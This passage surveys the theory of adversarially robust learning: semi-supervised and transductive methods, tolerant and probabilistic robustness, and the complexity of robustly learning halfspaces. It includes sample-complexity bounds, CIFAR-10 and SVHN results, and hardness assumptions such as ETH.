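Self-training needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues mixed in inputs that contain only noise. If a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise, so it needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total. At α = 1/2, it needs four times as many inputs.

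Both groups tested the idea on images, using ordinary training for the first network and adversarial training for the final one. The table gives their 2019 results as robust accuracy on test images. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

| Experiment | Labelled data only | With extra unlabelled images | With labels for the extra images |
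|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 52.6% | 56.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, all labels (Carmon and colleagues) | 55.4% | 62.5% | – |
| SVHN, 73,000 labels (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Where the true labels were available, they added at most 1.4 percentage points to the gain from the unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues also found that training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images beat adversarial training with all 50,000 labels. When they used ordinary training for the final network on the same images, it reached 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped only when combined with robust training.

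The unlabelled images used with CIFAR-10 were unusually relevant. They came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was taken from, and Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select the 500,000 that looked most like CIFAR-10's classes. They still measured noticeable gains when only half of the images were relevant.

### One dimension for labels, another for inputs

Carmon and colleagues asked whether enough unlabelled data would always close the gap. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) answers this for arbitrary classes and distributions, assuming that x always belongs to U(x). The answer uses the whole-set shattering dimension d_U and the robust shattering dimension ρ, where d_U ≤ ρ ≤ d.

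The simplest case shows why the number of labels needed depends on d_U. Suppose the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur. In the realizable setting, it can discard every hypothesis that changes its label near one of these inputs, just as a learner that knows every boundary volume can. The remaining hypotheses have a VC dimension of at most d_U on these inputs, so ordinary learning among them takes order (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels and produces a robust classifier.

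A learner with a finite unlabelled sample can't discard hypotheses so reliably. The general algorithm, called GRASS, works as follows in the realizable setting:

1. It treats each hypothesis as undefined, and therefore wrong, at every x where its label changes within U(x). It learns this partial class from the labelled examples and obtains a classifier h₁ with an ordinary error of at most ε/3.
2. It labels the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
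3. It runs an agnostic robust learner on these pseudo-labelled examples and outputs the result.

The classifier h₁ may have a large robust risk, since the first step does not control its labels on altered inputs. But a hypothesis with zero robust risk on the true labels has a robust risk of at most ε/3 on the pseudo-labels, because it can fail only where h₁ mislabels the original input. The agnostic learner adds at most ε/3 to that. Switching back from pseudo-labels to true labels adds at most another ε/3, so the final robust risk is at most ε.

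Up to logarithmic factors, GRASS needs

labelled examples: (d_U + log(1/δ)) / ε
unlabelled inputs: (d·d\* + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Attias and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least order d_U/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. With finite unlabelled data, a learner that saves labels in this way still needs at least order ρ/ε labelled and unlabelled examples in total. For the m triples, d_U = 0 and ρ = m, so the number of labels stays constant as m grows, but the total number of examples must grow.

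Halfspaces are a less artificial case. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and the adversary can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to r, then d_U is about 1/r², regardless of p. At r = 0.1, the bound on labels has about 100 in place of p + 1.

The 2026 theorems lower the unlabelled count. In the third step, the best hypothesis has a robust risk of at most ε/3, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound is much stronger when the lowest risk is small. If GRASS uses their learner, the product d·d\* falls to d, and the number of unlabelled inputs is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The labelled count stays the same because it comes from the first step.

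In 2022, Attias and colleagues noted that even a simpler version of GRASS, with an ordinary learner in its first step, needed only order d labels, while the best supervised bound at the time was exponential in d. The supervised bound is now also of order d/ε. Unlabelled data therefore save labels only when d_U is well below what supervised robust learning needs for the particular H and U.

### Three times the lowest risk

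The agnostic guarantee is weaker. If L is the lowest robust risk in H, GRASS reaches

3L + ε

with order d_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. The same three steps explain the factor. The classifier h₁ has an error of up to about L, so the best hypothesis has a robust risk of up to about 2L on the pseudo-labels, and going back to the true labels adds L again. With L = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.3 plus ε.

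More unlabelled data can't fix this, because a learner needs at least order ρ/ε² labels to reach L + ε even if it knows the input distribution exactly. For some classes, a learner with only order d_U labels can't guarantee any multiple of L below 3/2. In 2024, Attias still listed the best possible factor as an open question. The 2026 bounds reduce the number of unlabelled examples needed from d·d\*/ε² to d/ε², but they don't change the factor of 3.

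### Labelling a test set after the attack

The adversary had not altered the unlabelled inputs discussed so far. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied a learner that receives the test inputs after the adversary has altered them, and has to label only that batch. This is transductive learning, whereas an inductive learner must output a classifier before it sees any test input. A service that processes files overnight could use transductive learning. The adversary knows the learner, the training set and the true test labels, but it must choose all its perturbations before the learner responds.

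Suppose U(x) is a ball of radius r around x. In the realizable setting, the learner looks for a hypothesis in H that meets two conditions:

- it gives the correct label to everything within r of each training input;
- it gives a single label, right or wrong, to everything within r of each altered test input z.

The original test input x lies within r of z, so the second condition forces the hypothesis to give x and z the same label. The learner never sees x, but its errors on the altered batch are now the same as its errors on the original batch, and a standard VC argument bounds those. With n training and n test inputs, the fraction of wrong labels is at most

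(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.5%. The guarantee holds even if the adversary has also moved the training inputs by up to r.

This learner is proper, although proper inductive learners can fail completely. In the class with private points, a hypothesis that is wrong at an altered test input changes its label around that input, so the second condition rules it out. The adversary can't target the chosen hypothesis's private points because the learner chooses the hypothesis after the adversary alters the test inputs.

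The transductive guarantee uses a stricter comparison benchmark. An altered input z can be r away from x, and the second condition extends another r beyond z. To ensure that a suitable hypothesis exists, Montasser and colleagues must therefore assume that some hypothesis has zero robust risk at radius 2r. If the nearest positive and negative inputs on a line are 1 apart, a threshold can have zero robust risk for any r below 0.5, but the transductive guarantee needs r below 0.25.

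In the agnostic setting, the learner picks the hypothesis that violates the two conditions least often, and the benchmark doubles in a second way. The error is at most

2L₂ᵣ + O(√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)),

where L₂ᵣ is the lowest robust risk in H at radius 2r.

In ordinary learning, a simple method turns a transductive learner into an inductive one. It hides the labels of half the training examples and gives the transductive learner those inputs and the real test input as one batch. By symmetry, the test input is no more likely to be mislabelled than the others. This symmetry fails in the robust setting because the hidden examples are unaltered and the adversary can concentrate on the test input. The transductive guarantee allows a few errors in a large batch, and the adversary could arrange for the test input to be one of them.

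In 2021, Montasser and colleagues proved a bound linear in d for a transductive learner. This was an exponential improvement on any bound then known for inductive learners, but it held only against the weaker benchmark. Montasser's bagging learner has since removed that advantage. With clean training data, it achieves a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n in the realizable setting while assuming zero robust risk only at radius r, and like any inductive learner, it can label a batch one input at a time. The transductive learner keeps two advantages: it needs only one hypothesis instead of a vote, and it tolerates altered training inputs.

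## What becomes easier if worst-case robustness is relaxed?

The transductive learner competes with hypotheses that are robust at radius 2r, although the adversary can move inputs only by r. Tolerant learning allows the same kind of slack, but the designer chooses how much. Write R_s(h) for the robust risk of h at radius s. With probability at least 1 − δ, a tolerant learner must output a classifier f such that

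R_r(f) ≤ R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε for every h in H,

where γ > 0 is the tolerance. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced this definition. They argue that a designer rarely knows exactly how large a change should leave the label alone, so there is little point in matching the best hypothesis at one precise radius.

The benchmark can get worse as γ grows. At r = 0.4, some threshold has zero robust risk on the six points from the first section, and this stays true at the larger radius while γ is below 0.25. At γ = 0.25, the larger radius is 0.5 and every threshold makes a robust error on 4.5 or 5.5, so the learner only has to reach a robust risk of 1/6 + ε.

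### Rounding inputs to a grid

Suppose the inputs are numbers, r = 1 and γ = 0.1. Place grid points at the multiples of 0.2, so that every number is within 0.1 of a grid point. The learner runs RERM to get a classifier ĥ, but checks each training example only at the grid points within 1.1 of it, of which there are at most 12. Given an altered input z, the learner rounds z to the nearest grid point c and outputs ĥ(c).

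If this output is wrong for some z within 1 of x, then ĥ is wrong at a grid point c within 0.1 of z. That point is within 1.1 of x, so RERM checks it. The rounded classifier's robust risk at radius 1 is therefore at most the risk of ĥ on the grid, and any hypothesis's risk on the grid is at most its robust risk at radius 1.1. The slack lets us replace an infinite perturbation set with one of at most k = 12 points, for which v is at most of order d log k and RERM works.

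In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues proved that this works in p dimensions for every class with finite d, even in the agnostic setting. The number of grid points in a ball grows exponentially with p, so log k is of order p(log(1 + 1/γ) + log p), and the sample size grows in proportion to d log k. For CIFAR-10 images with a limit on the change to each pixel value, γ = 0.1 gives up to 12^3072 grid points, so log₂ k is about 11,000. Counting all perturbations of up to 8 steps per pixel value gave log₂ k = 12,557 without tolerance, so tolerance saves little data on these images.

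### Three earlier learners

The 2022 paper first presents perturb-and-smooth, a method closer to common practice. The learner moves each training input to a random point within distance (1 + γ)r, trains an ordinary learner once on the result, and labels a test input by the majority label within γr of it. If the majority label is wrong at a point z, the trained hypothesis is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. On the line with γ = 0.1, an interval of radius γr is 1/11 as long as one of radius (1 + γ)r, so the hypothesis is wrong on at least 1/22 of the larger interval. An ordinary error of ε/22 on the randomly moved data is therefore low enough to keep the robust error at most ε. In p dimensions the factor 11 becomes 11^p, which is about 26 billion at p = 10, and the sample size grows accordingly.

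Without slack, training on randomly moved points can fail completely. Suppose the data are a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 1, each with probability 1/2, and the adversary can move an input by any distance less than 1. Only the threshold at 0 has zero robust risk, and the learner has no chance of choosing exactly that threshold.

To avoid the exponential factor, Ashtiani and colleagues boosted ordinary hypotheses until their vote was wrong on only a tiny part of each large ball, then smoothed the vote to remove the remaining errors. The error of a boosted vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so making it exponentially small in p takes a number of rounds only proportional to p. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 630 rounds at p = 10 and 4,500 at p = 100. The sample size is of order dp log(1 + 1/γ)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend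 on the dual dimension d\* because smoothing replaces the uniform convergence over voters used in the 2019 learner.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, by Robi Bhattacharjee and four co-authors, studies when a learner can succeed while outputting a hypothesis in H. It allows perturbation sets of any shape and enlarges each by a distance t. Some slack is necessary even for familiar classes, such as halfspaces in two or more dimensions whose boundaries pass within a distance W of the origin. Each of these halfspaces labels part of any origin-centered sphere of radius slightly more than W positive, possibly just a small cap. The proof divides such a sphere into cells, assigns a different set of m out of 3m negative examples to each cell, and lets the adversary move exactly those examples into it. Every halfspace then makes robust errors on at least m of the 3m examples, and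 the counting argument for private points shows that proper learners fail.

With slack, a variant of RERM succeeds if H is regular, meaning that for some fixed radius, every point lies in a ball of that radius on which h gives a single label. The point need not be at the centre. Halfspaces are regular, as are classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries, but a hypothesis with an isolated private point is not. Regularity means that an error at one point comes with a whole ball of errors, which a fine enough grid can't miss. The learner chooses a random enlargement between nearly 0 and t and runs RERM on the enlarged sets. The lowest training error rises with the enlargement but can't exceed 1, so it can jump sharply at only a few places, and a random choice probably avoids them. If D is the largest diameter of a perturbation set, the sample size is of order

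dp log(pD/(εδt)) / ε².

### Nearly proper, but not proper

Ashtiani and colleagues removed the regularity condition in 2025. In the realizable setting, their method runs RERM once at radius (1 + γ)r and smooths the result over balls of radius γr. The learner needs no grid, because the finite set of test points appears only in the proof. They call it "almost proper" because its output is a hypothesis in H with a slightly shifted boundary.

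They also proved that the final adjustment is necessary in general, because for some class with d = 1, no proper learner succeeds, however large the tolerance. The proof adapts the class with private points. The centres must now be more than 2(1 + γ)r apart so that the larger intervals don't overlap. Each private point becomes a sequence that approaches the centre. Each hypothesis uses a different prime. With r = 1, for example, one outputs −1 at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and another at 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Powers of different primes never coincide, so no two hypotheses share a private point, and d is still 1.

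A hypothesis with such a sequence near a centre makes a robust error there at every positive radius. A hypothesis from the same block without one makes no robust error there, even at radius (1 + γ)r. On the hard distributions, these hypotheses therefore have the same robust risk at the two radii that the tolerant guarantee compares, r and (1 + γ)r. Some hypothesis has zero risk at radius (1 + γ)r, but a proper learner with m examples still has an average risk of at least 1/4 at radius r.

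Smoothing removes the difficulty because the sequences have zero total length. The majority label over any interval is therefore +1, so every smoothed hypothesis has zero robust risk on these distributions.

### What the slack buys now

Until August 2026, the best known bounds also required fewer examples when tolerance was allowed. Montasser points out that the d/ε bound for bagging removes the dependence on both p and γ, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound does not depend on either. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and terms in δ.

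| Learner | Slack | Examples | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth, 2022 | yes | d(1 + 1/γ)^p / ε | one ordinary call | smoothed hypothesis |
| Boost and smooth, 2022 | yes | dp / ε | boosting | smoothed vote |
| RERM on enlarged sets, regular H | yes | dp / ε² | one RERM call | hypothesis in H |
| RERM and smooth, 2025 | yes | dp / ε | one RERM call | smoothed hypothesis |
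| Bagging, 2026 | no | d / ε | order d\* RERM calls | vote |

Tolerance is now useful because it makes learners simpler. With tolerance, one RERM call is enough, whereas without it some classes cannot be learned with fewer than d\* calls, however much data the learner has. Smoothing moves some of the computation to prediction time, when the learner must sample labels around each input. Ashtiani and colleagues asked whether their techniques could avoid the dependence on p at γ = 1. The bagging theorem shows that some learner can avoid it, but does not show that a learner with a single RERM call can.

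### Ignoring rare perturbations

Tolerance still requires the output to be right at every point within r. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, dropped that requirement. They choose a probability distribution over U(x), such as the uniform one, and a small fraction τ. A hypothesis fails on (x, y) only if

Pr[h(z) ≠ y] > τ, for z drawn at random from U(x).

Private points no longer matter, because a random z almost never hits one.

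For two Gaussian classes and Euclidean balls, Robey and colleagues showed that the best linear classifier's risk under this definition exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk by only order 1/√p, for any fixed τ between 0 and 1/2. Under worst-case robustness, the gap doesn't shrink as p grows, because an adversary can move an input the full distance r towards the boundary, while a random perturbation of length r moves it only about r/√p in that direction.

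Their result on sample complexity is narrower than their description of it. They list as a contribution that the sample complexity is "the same as ERM", and Robey (2025) repeats this in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The proposition behind it shows only that, for each τ₀ below 1/2, there is a specially built class that needs on the order of log₂(1/τ₀) examples in the worst case but a constant number when τ is between τ₀ and 1 − τ₀. At τ₀ = 0.01, the logarithm is only 6.6.

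To train a network, they replace the yes-or-no loss with the average loss over the worst fraction τ of random perturbations, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). It equals the minimum over α of

α + E[max(loss − α, 0)] / τ.

The training procedure draws random perturbations of each image, adjusts a threshold α by gradient steps, then updates the network's weights using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds α. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding a worst perturbation.

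On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.3% for a network adversarially trained with PGD. Under a PGD attack, the resulting network's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network and 1.3% for an ordinary one.

### A jump or a slope

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, by Vinod Raman, Unique Subedi and Ambuj Tewari, showed that learning can remain harder than usual even when rare perturbations are ignored. They proved that for every τ below 1, there is a class with d ≤ 1 that no proper learner can learn under Robey and colleagues' definition, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls with the uniform distribution.

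Changing the private points shows how this can happen. Let τ = 10% and let each perturbation set be an interval of length 2. Every hypothesis in the block outputs −1 on the same stretch of length 0.2 near each centre, which is exactly 10% of the interval. This shared stretch adds nothing to d because the hypotheses all agree on it. Each private point becomes a private stretch of length 0.01. A hypothesis with a private stretch in the interval is wrong on 10.5% of it and fails, while one without is wrong on 10% and passes. The learner again has to guess which unseen centres matter.

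The trouble comes from the jump in the loss at τ. Let s be the share of perturbations that h gets wrong. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss is a Lipschitz function of s, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant M, then ERM on that loss learns every class with finite d. The sample size is of order

(dM² log(M/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The proof starts with a single rule that moves every input in a fixed way, such as a shift by 0.3. The moved inputs are an ordinary sample, so the hypotheses can match random signs on them no better than usual. Averaging over random rules can't increase this ability, and a loss of slope M multiplies it by at most M. The average error s over all perturbations has M = 1. The loss min(s/τ, 1) has M = 1/τ and approaches the worst case as τ shrinks. In the example above, this loss equals 1 at both 10% and 10.5%, so the learner's guess no longer matters.

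A bounded slope is sufficient for ERM to work but not necessary. ERM also works with the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs, which isn't a Lipschitz function of s.

Even with the jump, proper learning becomes possible if the learner competes with a stricter benchmark, as in tolerant learning. Suppose the test loss allows a fraction τ of errors but the benchmark loss allows only τ\* < τ. An intermediate loss that rises steadily from 0 at τ\* to 1 at τ lies between them and has bounded slope. The learner minimises the benchmark loss on the training set, and uniform convergence of the intermediate loss, which the learner never has to compute, extends the guarantee to the test loss. The sample size is of order d/((τ − τ\*)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The same argument shows that, under a condition similar to regularity, plain RERM is a tolerant learner without a random enlargement.

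The learner's risk can also be compared with the lowest worst-case risk of any classifier in H. RERM then needs on the order of d/(τ²ε²) examples, and its guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over perturbations. Even where RERM fails to learn a classifier that is robust in the worst case, it still learns one that is robust to most perturbations.

### Trained networks

Adversarial training approximates RERM, so the last result suggests that it should also protect against random perturbations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested this on 229 networks trained on seven image datasets. In most cases adversarial training beat methods designed for probabilistic robustness at their own task. These are results for one network architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value and τ = 1%:

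| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack | Pass at τ = 1%, correctly classified images | Pass at τ = 1%, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

The last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the column before it. Adversarial training ranks first when only correctly classified images are counted, but last when all images are counted. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, and they criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the others. Their method is suitable for measuring how stable correct answers are, but training with random noise gives the most images labelled both correctly and stably at this radius. At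 four times the radius, adversarial training is ahead on both measures. Random perturbations leave 94.9% of its correct answers unchanged, against 70.5% for noise training. As shares of all images, these are about 80% and 66%.

The gap between training and test performance on random perturbations was 3.9 percentage points for CVaR training and 11.4 for PGD training. CVaR training took 61 seconds per pass through the data, twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as requiring considerably less computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of this kind.

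Probabilistic robustness is a sensible goal when perturbations arise by chance, as with sensor noise. However, it allows rare failures, which are what an attacker looks for, and in high dimensions these can be extremely rare and still easy to reach. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 dimensions. If the permitted perturbations form a Euclidean ball of radius r, and a flat decision boundary lies r/10 from its centre, only about one random perturbation in 70 million crosses the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction needs only a tenth of the permitted distance to reach it.

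## When can robust halfspaces be learned efficiently?

For a halfspace, a formula gives the effect of the worst perturbation, so the learner doesn't have to search for it. This makes halfspaces a natural class for studying RERM's running time, which bounds on the number of RERM calls leave out. The running time depends mainly on the labels. Polynomial time is enough for most perturbation sets of interest if some halfspace is robustly correct on every example, but if the labels can be wrong in any pattern, the best known algorithms for arbitrary distributions take time exponential in 1/r².

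### Robustness as a margin

Let h_w output the sign of w·x, and let the adversary add to x any vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ r. The worst it can do is

min over u of y(w·(x + u)) = y(w·x) − r‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm, is again the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. So h_w is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when

y(w·x) / ‖w‖\* > r.

The left side, usually called the example's margin, is the signed distance used earlier to bound v for halfspaces. If the adversary's limit is on Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), the dual norm is also ℓ2. If the limit applies to each entry separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

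Suppose the data are a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). Both have the same margin for every w.

| w | Margin under ℓ2 | Margin under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 |

The best w points at the positive example under ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it puts no weight on the second feature, because any weight there helps the adversary more than the classifier. At r = 1.9, the halfspace with w = (1, t) is robust under ℓ2 for t between −0.09 and 1.62, but under ℓ∞ only for t between −0.03 and 0.11. At r = 2.1, the ℓ2 range shrinks to between 0.11 and 1.06, and no halfspace is robust under ℓ∞.

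These ranges are intervals because y(w·x) − r‖w‖\* is a concave function of w. In any dimension, the weight vectors that make it positive on every training example form a convex set. In the realizable setting, RERM only has to find a point in that set, and for ℓ∞ perturbations this is a linear program.

### Perturbation sets of other shapes

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extended this to general perturbation sets. U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace that labels every point of U(x) correctly also labels every weighted average of those points correctly. The learner can therefore replace U(x) with its convex hull. It then needs a separation oracle, which takes x and a point z and either confirms that z is in the hull or returns a hyperplane separating z from the hull.

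Their algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which finds a point in a convex set by repeatedly cutting away regions that can't contain one. It applies the method at two levels:

- To attack a given w at x, it searches for a point of U(x) that h_w mislabels. Such points form a convex set, so the method either finds one or establishes that none exists.
- To find w, it uses each successful attack z as a cut. The current w has y(w·z) ≤ 0, whereas every robust solution has y(w·z) > 0.

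The outer search takes on the order of p²b steps, where b is the number of bits needed to encode the solutions and the data. Since v is at most p + 1 for norm balls, a sample of moderate size is enough. The whole procedure therefore runs in time polynomial in p, b, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Montasser and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any efficient procedure for computing the robust loss of halfspaces yields an efficient approximate separation oracle. To test whether z lies in a convex U(x), one can look for a halfspace that labels all of U(x) positive and z negative, which exists only if z lies outside U(x). This doesn't prove that learning needs an oracle, because a learner might succeed without computing the robust loss.

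The theorem also applies to halfspaces over computed features, if an oracle exists for the perturbed features. When the features include all products of two inputs, the classifiers are degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, which output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Under ℓ∞, an efficient oracle for these features could maximise any quadratic polynomial over a cube, an NP-hard problem. Non-robust learning of this class takes polynomial time, but Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved in 2019 that RERM for it is intractable even in the realizable setting, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

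### Random label noise

Suppose a halfspace has margin above r at every input, but noise flips each label independently with probability η < 1/2. The lowest possible risk is then η, and usually no halfspace fits the sample.

A common remedy is to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s/r), where s is the margin. But its penalty for a flipped label grows with the input's distance from the boundary, so a few distant flipped examples can pull the boundary the wrong way. Montasser and colleagues changed the loss to

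(1 − λ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r, and λ(1 − s/r) if s > r,

with λ slightly above η. Beyond the margin, the loss on a correct label keeps falling at a rate that almost cancels the rising loss on a flipped one. The table shows the average loss over the noise for η = λ = 0.1.

| Margin before the noise | r/2 | r | 2r | 3r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted loss | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

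The adjusted loss is still convex, so a form of gradient descent can minimise it in time polynomial in p, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η). For inputs in the unit ball of an ℓ2, ℓ∞ or similar norm, the resulting halfspace has robust risk at most η + ε. The paper's summary theorem states this bound for radius r, but the detailed theorem proves it for r/2, and a remark extends it to cr for any fixed c < 1.

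### Labels wrong in any pattern

In the agnostic setting, complexity theorists have strong evidence that even ordinary learning of halfspaces is intractable for arbitrary distributions. Robust learning at the exact radius is then intractable too, so researchers look for a halfspace f with

R₍₁₋ν₎ᵣ(f) ≤ αL + ε,

where L is the lowest robust risk of any halfspace at radius r. The slack consists of a small reduction ν in the radius and a factor α slightly above 1. Inputs lie in the unit ball of the adversary's norm.

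Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, achieved this under ℓ2 for α = 1.01. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in p and 1/ε, multiplied by 2^(1/r²) with constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. A year later, the same authors gave a simpler algorithm that also handles ℓ∞, in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). It uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes when some halfspace has margin r on every example. For α = 1.1, each run repeats these steps up to M + 1 times:

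1. Train the online learner on the corrections chosen so far, which gives a halfspace w.
2. List the training examples on which w makes a robust error at the reduced radius.
3. If the list is empty, return w. Otherwise toss a coin, and either return w or add a random example from the list to the corrections.

A correction may have a wrong label. But if w makes more than 1.1 times as many robust errors as the best halfspace, then the best halfspace is right on at least 1/11 of the listed examples, and each round succeeds with probability at least 1/22. The online learner can't make M + 1 mistakes on examples that the best halfspace fits, so a run in which every round succeeds must return a good w. It is enough to repeat the procedure about 22^(M+1) times and keep the best result, though this takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs even for M = 10.

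For fixed ν, M is of order 1/r² under ℓ2 and (log p)/r² under ℓ∞. The running times are

ℓ2: 2^O(1/r²) · poly(p/ε)
ℓ∞: p^O(1/r²) · poly(1/ε).

The extra log p makes the exponent of p grow as r shrinks, instead of staying fixed. If CIFAR-10 pixel values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an adversary who can change each value by 8 of the 256 steps has r ≈ 0.063. Then p^(1/r²) is about 10^886, even without the constant in the exponent.

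Under ℓ2, a random projection to roughly 1/r² dimensions preserves most margins, so the hard part of the search need not depend on the number of features, p. Under ℓ∞, a good weight vector w may spread its weight equally over about 1/r² of the p features, and the learner has to find which ones.

The 2020 paper turns this search into a hardness proof. The proof starts from Label Cover, a problem in which each of k players chooses one label from a long list, and the choices within certain groups must match. The vector w has an entry for every player and label, and each chosen label's entry is 1/k. The main test examples add up matching entries within each group, then combine the sums with random signs. Suppose k = 10,000 and each group has 100 players. If the choices match within every group, there are 100 sums of 0.01, and their signed total is typically about 0.1. If no two players match,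 there are 10,000 entries of 0.0001, and the total is typically about 0.01. Consistent choices therefore produce a much larger margin, of order 1/√k. A proper learner much faster than p^(1/r²) would solve Label Cover much faster than trying all the choices.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

All the lower bounds in these two papers are for proper learners, and each depends on an unproved assumption. In the table, f is any function, o(·) means "of smaller order than", and c is a small positive constant.

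| Norm | Proper learner that would violate the assumption | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Any constant α, time 2^((1/r)^1.99) · poly(p/ε) | Randomised ETH | refuted |
| ℓ∞ | α = 1.5 and some fixed ν, time f(1/r) · p^o(1/r²) · poly(1/ε) | Randomised Gap-ETH | refuted |
| ℓ2 | α = 1, time f(1/r) · poly(p, 1/ε) | W[1] is not in randomised FPT | open |
| ℓ2 | α = (1/r)^c, polynomial time | NP ≠ RP and the Sliding Scale Conjecture | open |

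The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to N variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under ETH, this takes 2^(cN) steps for some c > 0. Under Gap-ETH, it takes that long even to distinguish satisfiable lists from lists where every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the conditions. The assumption about W[1] implies that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a network in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

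In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. Any such algorithm also distinguishes the two cases in Gap-ETH, so both hypotheses are false, including their randomised versions. The first two rows of the table therefore no longer rule anything out. This does not give a faster learner, but it removes the support for the claim that ℓ∞ is provably harder than ℓ2. The only remaining difference is between the best known algorithms.

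The ℓ2 bound would hold almost unchanged under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(N^a) steps for every a < 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that a learner with running time 2^((1/r)^1.99) would solve the gap version of 3-SAT in about 2^(N^0.995) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict the weaker assumption. According to Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(N log log N / √log N) steps, up to a polynomial factor, which for large N is still far more than 2^(N^0.995). The ℓ∞ bound would not follow from the weaker assumption, because it excludes every exponent of smaller order than 1/r².

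The refutation doesn't speed up any realistic computation either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

Improper learners may be faster than proper ones. For ordinary error, measured against the best robust halfspace, known improper learners take time of about 2^(1/r) instead of 2^(1/r²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At r = 0.1, ignoring those factors, that is 2^10 instead of 2^100. However, they need a number of examples exponential in 1/r, whereas the proper ℓ2 learner needs order 1/(ε²r²). Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether improper learners can be much faster in the robust problem.

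### Log-concave inputs

The algorithms above must work for any distribution in the unit ball. Lange and Vasilyan restrict the distribution of inputs but still allow labels to be wrong in any pattern. They assume that the inputs have a log-concave density, which is one whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian. The inputs must also have mean zero, the same variance in every direction and light tails. Under these assumptions, the boundary volume of any halfspace is at most of order r, so no margin is needed.

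Typical inputs now have length about √p. Scaling them to fit the unit ball would divide r by √p, which would raise the time from 2^O(1/r²) to 2^O(p/r²). Polynomial regression avoids this exponential dependence on p. It fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the labels, then outputs +1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The method takes time p^(1/ε²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, and is the best known for ordinary agnostic learning in this setting.

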